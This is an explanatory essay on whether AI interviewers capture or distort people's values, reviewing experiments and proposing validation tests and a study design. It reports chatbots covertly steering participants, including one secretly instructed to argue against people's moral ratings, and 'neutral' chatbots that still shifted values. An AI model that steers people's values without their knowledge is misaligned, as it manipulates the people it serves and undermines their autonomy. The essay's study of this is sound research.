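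Most of what the canvassers did also belongs in a good interview about values. They asked people to explain their views, describe a concrete episode and reflect on it. The experiment couldn't show which of these steps mattered, but Kalla and Broockman came closer to showing this in a study published in 2020. Conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigrants. Otherwise identical conversations that also included a non-judgemental exchange of personal stories changed attitudes for at least four months. The exchange of stories, which was the part most like an interview, therefore seems to have caused the change.

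The canvassers influenced voters partly by choosing which experience to ask about. Asking the same voters about a time when a stranger had made them uneasy might have shifted their views in the other direction, though neither question contains an argument.

### A neutral chatbot that shifted people's values

The canvassers wanted to persuade people. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values without trying to persuade them. In each of the three rounds of a preregistered experiment, 200 American adults read a real dilemma posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered 19 questions from Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. One concerned a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked their current city.

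Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", and not to advocate values, recommend anything or settle the question. The instructions named no values. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma, and could not reply to it.

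The main outcome was a score for personal focus. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their answers, so that people who rate everything highly would not stand out. They then calculated

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. A score of zero means personal and social values have equal weight. All four groups initially leaned slightly toward social values, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47.

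After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had shifted toward the personal side compared with the group that read the text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Deliberate attempts to change people's values have had effects of roughly this size. Most of the shift came from higher self-enhancement scores, and people didn't report caring much less about others.

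By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the groups no longer differed significantly, with gaps ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. About a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group, whose score kept rising. The third round also used a new dilemma, so the shift may have faded because people were thinking about something else. Nobody tested whether returning to the earlier dilemma would have brought the shift back.

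The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings caused it, because earlier studies found that commercial chatbots express values typical of rich Western countries. But the conversations also lasted 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, and the fixed text added no considerations. Some of the shift may have come from extra thought, or from ideas that people raised themselves. How favourably people rated their chatbot didn't predict how far they moved.

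An interviewer that only asks questions might influence people less than these chatbots, which could also raise considerations. But the participants were advising strangers, and people discussing their own lives might shift more. Either way, a values profile recorded right after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation's influence.

### Chatbots that push in one direction

A chatbot instructed to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly argued against their rating. It pushed for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below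 5. They discussed four other cases with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for the changes in the persuasive condition. Drift was possible because the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them. The neutral condition would not show this drift, because its average was already near the middle.

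Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that the participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Asking them directly would have been a better test. Still, the result suggests that respondents' ratings are weak evidence of an interviewer's neutrality, including the good ratings for impartiality in *AI Conversational Interviewing*.

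Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were most persuasive on political issues when they packed their messages with information. An interviewer can seemingly avoid this easily, but selective emphasis can be enough to sway people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues gave 336 Americans the same facts about defence spending through three chatbots. One framed the facts in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one neutrally. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the other two shifted their preferred budgets in the direction of the framing.

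However, a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts resisted it, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases. An interviewer who frames questions in terms of the wrong values can therefore also distort answers by provoking resistance.

### Which changes are acceptable

Suppose the woman begins an interview convinced that she should exercise more, and ends it convinced that she would rather spend her evenings with her daughter. She says she wanted this all along. The interviewer may have helped her find out what she values, or may have talked her into it.

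Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of desire supports the favourable reading. He argued that a desire is fully a person's own when she wants to be moved by it. An unwilling addict, for example, does not want to be moved by his craving. On this view, a value the woman has examined and endorsed is more truly hers than one she absorbed without thinking. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on a related idea when they ask participants which of two values is wiser.

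An interviewer can produce a person's endorsement of a value as well as the value itself. Gerald Dworkin accepted that reflection matters but added that it must be free of manipulation, a condition he called procedural independence. This condition is hard to apply because every interviewer chooses some questions over others. In 1991 John Christman proposed asking instead whether the person would have resisted the change in her values if she had paid attention to how it was happening.

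Teng and colleagues' results support the critics. The chatbot made people stricter or more lenient according to its instructions, so their agreement with the new rating can't show that it was closer to their real values. But an interviewer can't get people to endorse just anything. The lenient chatbot moved ratings by only about half a point out of nine, and many people in the defence study wouldn't change their minds. It also makes little sense to protect people's first answers from all influence, since those answers may already have been influenced by others. The woman's belief that she ought to go to the gym, for example, may have come from an advertisement.

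A better test than endorsement is whether the result depends on which way the interviewer leans. If an interviewer who leans towards fitness and one who leans towards family life would both leave the woman wanting her evenings at home, that conclusion probably reflects something about her. If each would persuade her of its own view, she may have no settled preference yet. Researchers can run this test on groups but not on one person, because she can't have her first conversation with both interviewers. They could instead try a version of Christman's test by showing her the interviewer's instructions and the transcript, then asking whether she stands by her conclusion. Her answer would be only weak evidence, because of choice blindness.

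### Safeguards against steering

Neutral probes, such as "Can you say more about that?", guard against leading wording, but the interviewer still influences the answers by choosing which ones to probe. Instructions to stay neutral also don't guarantee neutral behaviour. The voice interviewer in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* was told to ask one question at a time, yet 29% of the turns in which it asked a question contained several. The Copenhagen study *Can AI interview?* let the model write only follow-ups to fixed questions. But the guide had 14 fixed questions, including two yes-or-no questions, and participants answered more than twice that many on average, so the model must have written most of the questions they answered.

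Rahman and colleagues also began every conversation with the same prewritten message, so that the chatbot couldn't start by agreeing with the participant's first opinion. An interviewer asking about values needs to hear that opinion, but it can ask for examples that don't fit the opinion as often as it asks for examples that do.

Models can share tendencies, so using several interviewers helps only if they differ enough. In the value-shift experiment, chatbots from three companies moved people in nearly the same direction and by similar amounts, and the shift was visible only in comparison with a fixed text. A useful panel would therefore include a printed form and a human interviewer. Adding two interviewers with openly opposite leanings would show how far the answers can move.

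Measuring values before and after the interview can reveal a change, though the first measurement is itself an act of asking. It needs a comparison group, because scores drift anyway, and different questions each time, so that people can't repeat their earlier answers from memory. It also works much better for groups than for individuals. Rahman and colleagues' sets of 19 questions had an average reliability of 0.76 for the four broad values, and the standard deviation of the personal-focus score was 0.84. If that score was about as reliable, chance alone would typically change one person's result between two sets by

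0.84 × √(2 × (1 − 0.76)) ≈ 0.58 points.

That is more than the average shift the chatbots caused, so a designer could find that an interviewer changes people's answers on average without being able to tell whether it changed the woman's.

Delaying confirmation is easy and would probably have caught the shift in that experiment, which had largely disappeared by the next task. The designer could send the woman her summary a week later and ask her to correct it without the interviewer present. A delay can't catch changes like those Teng and colleagues found, which were still there after two weeks, or those from the canvassing, which lasted for months. A change that fades isn't necessarily a mistake, because she may have understood something in the conversation and then slipped back into habit. If her two answers differ, the record should keep both, with their dates and what she was discussing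 each time.

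## Testing whether an interview captured a person's values

Suppose the woman with the gym membership corrects her summary a week after the interview, and the new version ranks time with her daughter above her health. Nothing can show for certain which version is right. A researcher can check an answer about half bathrooms against a floor plan, but has no such record for checking values, least of all values the woman formed while talking.

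Researchers rely on indirect tests of whether an interview captured a person's values. They can ask the person whether the record is right, repeat the interview, send a different interviewer, or use the record to predict the person's answers to other questions or later choices. A poor interview can pass any one of these tests, but the reason usually differs from test to test, so passing several different tests is better evidence than passing the same one repeatedly.

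### The respondent's own verdict

Respondents tend to approve of their records. In the moral graph trial, for example, 89.1% felt well represented. Approval shows that the respondent found nothing plainly wrong in the record, and only the respondent can say whether it leaves out something they had in mind. But respondents would also approve of a vague summary such as "You care about your family but also need time for yourself", which fits almost everyone.

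People's approval of an interview's record of their views is easier to interpret with a comparison group. Geiecke and Jaravel asked people who had typed their views into text boxes to rate how accurate their own text was. An interview should score at least as well. These ratings still measure only how accurate a record seems.

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared the accuracy of predictions about people's taste with people's own judgments of those predictions. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, then typed answers to 35 questions about their taste from an AI interviewer. Five AI systems and five other participants predicted each person's ratings of 45 of the photographs. The researchers then showed people sets of nine photographs, sorted by each predictor's scores,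 and asked which orders came closest to their own taste. People preferred the AI systems' orders to those of other participants, and the AI systems' predictions were also more accurate. But people's ranking of the AI systems differed from the ranking by measured error. Abe and colleagues suggest that people may judge by a few specific cases. People might likewise approve a summary of their values because of one vivid detail, even if the rest is wrong.

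Researchers can score whether the woman picks her own summary from a set that includes other people's. If the set has three others, from people of similar age and family situation, she would pick her own 25% of the time by guessing. The researchers would have to remove events such as her father's stroke, or she could identify her summary from those events even if it misdescribed her values.

### Agreement between repeated interviews

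If a second interview some weeks later finds the same values, the first record probably didn't depend on the person's mood that day. Perfect agreement is unlikely, because people's answers vary even when they retake the same survey. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 American adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. Participants chose the same answer 79.5% of the time. The researchers repeated every measure except the interview, so this figure is a standard for survey answers, not interview records.

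Researchers can also get a higher consistency score by repeating the interview sooner. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with earlier studies that had waited two years between rounds, and answers to 108 of them were more consistent over two weeks. People may remember what they said two weeks ago, while some really change their minds over two years.

An interviewer who asks the same leading question twice may also get the same wrong answer twice. Dishonest respondents can be especially consistent. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* describes interviewees who read out answers generated by ChatGPT. Anyone who kept the script could repeat it word for word a month later, which an honest person could not do.

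Records can also agree because they contain only what is true of nearly everybody. Suppose interviewers note whether family is among a person's main values, and it is for 90% of people. The records of two strangers will then match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If two interviews with the same person match 85% of the time, the improvement as a share of what was possible is

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

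Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. It is 0 when the records of two interviews with the same person agree no more often than those of interviews with two different people, and 1 when they always match.

### Agreement between interviewers

A second interviewer who hasn't seen the first record can check for the effects of the first one's habits. If both conclude that the woman dislikes being watched, the idea probably didn't come from one interviewer's way of asking, but it could still come from an assumption they share. When the 30 participants in the image study predicted other people's ratings, all of them erred, on average, towards their own taste. Two interviewers who both love exercise could therefore agree that the woman does too.

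In research on the stock market, AI and human interviewers reached similar results. *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (Chopra and Haaland, 2023) used an AI to interview 381 people about why they owned no shares. Many believed that investing requires the knowledge to pick good stocks and avoid bad ones. *Rethinking the Stock Market Participation Puzzle* (Duraj, Grunow and colleagues, 2025) used in-depth interviews led by human experts to study investors and non-investors in Germany, then checked the findings in a survey of more than 7,000 people. Geiecke and Jaravel note that the two studies' results agree well.

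The belief is therefore unlikely to be a product of one AI interviewer's wording. But the two teams interviewed different people, so they agree only on how common the belief is in a population. If an interviewer wrongly attributed the belief to ten people and missed it in ten others, the total would still be correct. To test whether interviewers agree about an individual, each would have to interview the same person.

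### Predicting other answers

A good record should help a reader guess how the person would answer questions the interviewer never asked. Researchers can test this by holding back some of the person's answers and counting how many a predictor gets right. If the predictor does better than it would by always giving the most common answer, the record contains information about this particular person.

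Park and colleagues ran a large test of this kind. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on society. The researchers then gave the transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the participant, and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They had first removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows results from a November 2026 revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

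| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

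The 2024 version of the paper reported that simulations based on interviews were 85% accurate. Park and colleagues had calculated this figure by dividing the simulations' accuracy by the participants' own consistency, so it wasn't the share of correct answers, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out. With the newer figures, the same calculation gives 69.4 / 79.5 = 87%.

Dividing in this way makes every method look good. Even someone who knows nothing about the person and always gives the most common answer scores 75%. The last column starts from that baseline instead:

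(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

So the interview provided half of the improvement that would bring predictions up to people's own consistency.

That consistency isn't a true upper limit either. Suppose the woman would answer yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest. Her answers on two different days will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a program that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. Dividing its accuracy by her consistency gives a score of 118%, even though the program has no information about her that she lacks.

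A shallow interview could do well on this test. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Many survey answers follow from ordinary facts. An interviewer who learns that someone is a full-time student can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work, without learning anything about her values. The interviews best predicted answers on subjects such as work, religion and well-being, but answers to other survey questions better predicted attitudes. The survey also took most people about an hour, half as long as the interview. Still, the two together predicted more than either alone, so the interviews did contain something the survey had missed.

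Another check is whether a simulation resembles the person or just people in general. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. Adding interviews and survey answers raised agreement with the person to 73% and lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64%.

*Identity from the Outside* calls the original study the strongest evidence on how closely a simulation can match a particular person, but objects that it tests only recorded answers, not whether people who know the participant well would recognise her or whether the match lasts. Three of the study's researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. Independent teams can repeat part of the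 work with a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025). It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions over four rounds, the last of which repeats earlier tasks. Because the data come from questionnaires, they can't show what an interview adds.

### Why the image-taste result needs care

Abe and colleagues' main result sounds more impressive than Park's. Their AI system predicted a person's ratings of photographs better than other participants did, even though those participants had seen summaries of the same interview and 255 of the person's ratings. The system's error was even smaller than the average difference between people's first ratings and those they gave more than two weeks later.

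This doesn't show that the system knew people's taste better than they did. If each rating is a person's stable taste plus some random variation, the difference between two of her ratings includes that variation twice, while the error of a perfect prediction of her stable taste includes it only once. If the variation is normally distributed, that prediction's average error would be 1/√2, or about 71%, of the average difference between her two ratings.

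The interview also contributed very little. The AI system had learned from the same 255 ratings. An image model trained on those ratings had an average error of 0.561 points. The full system's error was 0.549 with the interview and 0.552 without it, so the interview reduced the error by 0.003 points on a five-point scale. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because the full system was significantly better than the image model only when it included the interview. But that doesn't mean the two versions differed significantly from each other. To test the interview, the researchers would need a predictor that used only the conversation.

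### Predicting later choices

A choice with real consequences is a more demanding test than another question, since people can call themselves generous without giving anything up. Park's participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interviews were off by an average of 0.28, the same error as guessing that everyone would make the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved.

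Chopra and Haaland had more success. In May 2024, eight to nine months after their stock market interviews, 266 participants returned for a follow-up. Their trial registration lists three outcomes with money at stake: demand for insurance against losses, willingness to pay for an investment course, and beliefs about how well actively managed funds perform. The abstract reports that the interviews predicted economic behaviour eight months later, but not how strongly.

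This suggests that at least some of what people told the AI reflected how they actually make choices. However, the researchers tested selected themes from the interviews and registered the study in December 2024, after the follow-up, so the registration can't show that they chose the themes before seeing the results. A theme could also predict choices because it reflects a person's circumstances, such as income. People who say they can't afford to invest probably have low incomes, which a form with one question could also reveal. An interview about values should have to predict choices better than such a form.

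Steering can also produce correct predictions, if an interviewer talks someone into wanting the course and she then buys it. An accurate record can still fail the test, because the woman might tell the truth about wanting to exercise but drive home when she sees the row of people on treadmills.

### When reports and behaviour disagree

Anthropic found a mismatch of this sort in its 2025 study of professionals. In interviews, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them at work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic analysed how people used Claude, it classified 47% of tasks as collaborative and 49% as delegated, and left the rest unclassified.

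Anthropic mentions several possible explanations for the difference between the interviews and the conversation logs. Interviewees may exaggerate how much of the work they do themselves. They may also differ from the people whose conversations Anthropic analysed, or use other companies' AI for different tasks. And a conversation can look like delegation even if the user rewrites the result afterwards, because the rewriting doesn't appear in the log.

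The interview percentages are also shares of people, while the log percentages are shares of tasks. Suppose every professional collaborated with AI on 55% of tasks and delegated the other 45%. They could all truthfully say that AI's main role was collaborative, so the interview figure would be 100% and the log figure 55%, and both would be correct.

To find out who is right, a researcher would have to compare people's accounts with their own conversations, with their consent, and ask them what they did with particular results. This would remove the differences in who and what was counted. It might not settle whether a task was collaborative, because someone who spends an hour checking a finished draft may consider that working together, while a classifier has only one request and one reply to go on.

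### A fair test of human and AI interviewers

None of these studies shows whether an AI or an expert human captures a person's values better. Park and colleagues report that in a pilot, their AI interviewer's transcripts were as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers. The Copenhagen experiment was too small to settle the matter and didn't measure later choices. A decisive study would need to combine the tests and be much larger. One possible design has five steps:

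1. Researchers randomly assign 1,152 adults to three equal groups. One group talks to expert human interviewers, one talks to an AI, and one spends the same amount of time on a written questionnaire about values.
2. Twenty-four experienced interviewers each see 16 people face to face for an hour. The AI interviews by voice for an hour, using a current model and instructions that its designers have tested on that model. Both cover the same topics, and nobody changes the model during the study.
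3. A month later, half of the people in each interview group have a second interview. The researchers randomly give half of these people a human interviewer they haven't met and the other half the AI. Everyone also tries to pick out the summary of her first session from among four.
4. Three months after the first session, everyone makes 20 real choices, such as between $40 and a family swimming pass, and receives the result of one chosen at random. Nobody outside the research team, including the interviewers and the AI's designers, knows the choices in advance.
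5. The same predictors read the records of the first sessions, without being told who or what asked the questions, and guess each person's choices.

If the humans interview face to face and the AI interviews by voice, the study can't separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of the medium. It would still show which to use in practice, because each would work under good conditions. The second interviews would show whether records depend on the kind of interviewer. If two AI interviews with the same person usually agree, but an AI interview and a human interview often don't, at least one kind of interviewer influences the answers in a consistent way.

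The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose this is 3 percentage points in the share of choices that predictors guess correctly. If they guess about 65% correctly, luck alone gives individual scores over 20 choices a standard deviation of about 11 points. Since some people are also more predictable than others, 13 is a reasonable assumption for the total. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

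n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 13² / 3² ≈ 295 people.

Human interviewers also differ from one another. If these differences account for 2% of the variance and each interviewer sees 16 people, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.02 = 1.3, which raises the number to 384 per group. (The AI group doesn't strictly need the increase, because the study compares one particular AI with human experts in general.)

If the human and AI groups got the same average score, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about two points in each direction, which would rule out a three-point advantage for either. But we would learn little about values from the tie if neither group did better than the questionnaire group, which could easily happen given the results of Park's money games.

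Each interviewer might also do better on a different test. The AI's records might predict choices better, while more people recognise themselves in the summaries from human interviews. Someone forecasting demand for swimming passes should then use the AI. A doctor helping a patient decide about treatment would have more reason to choose the human, because the patient has to be able to correct the record and argue from it.
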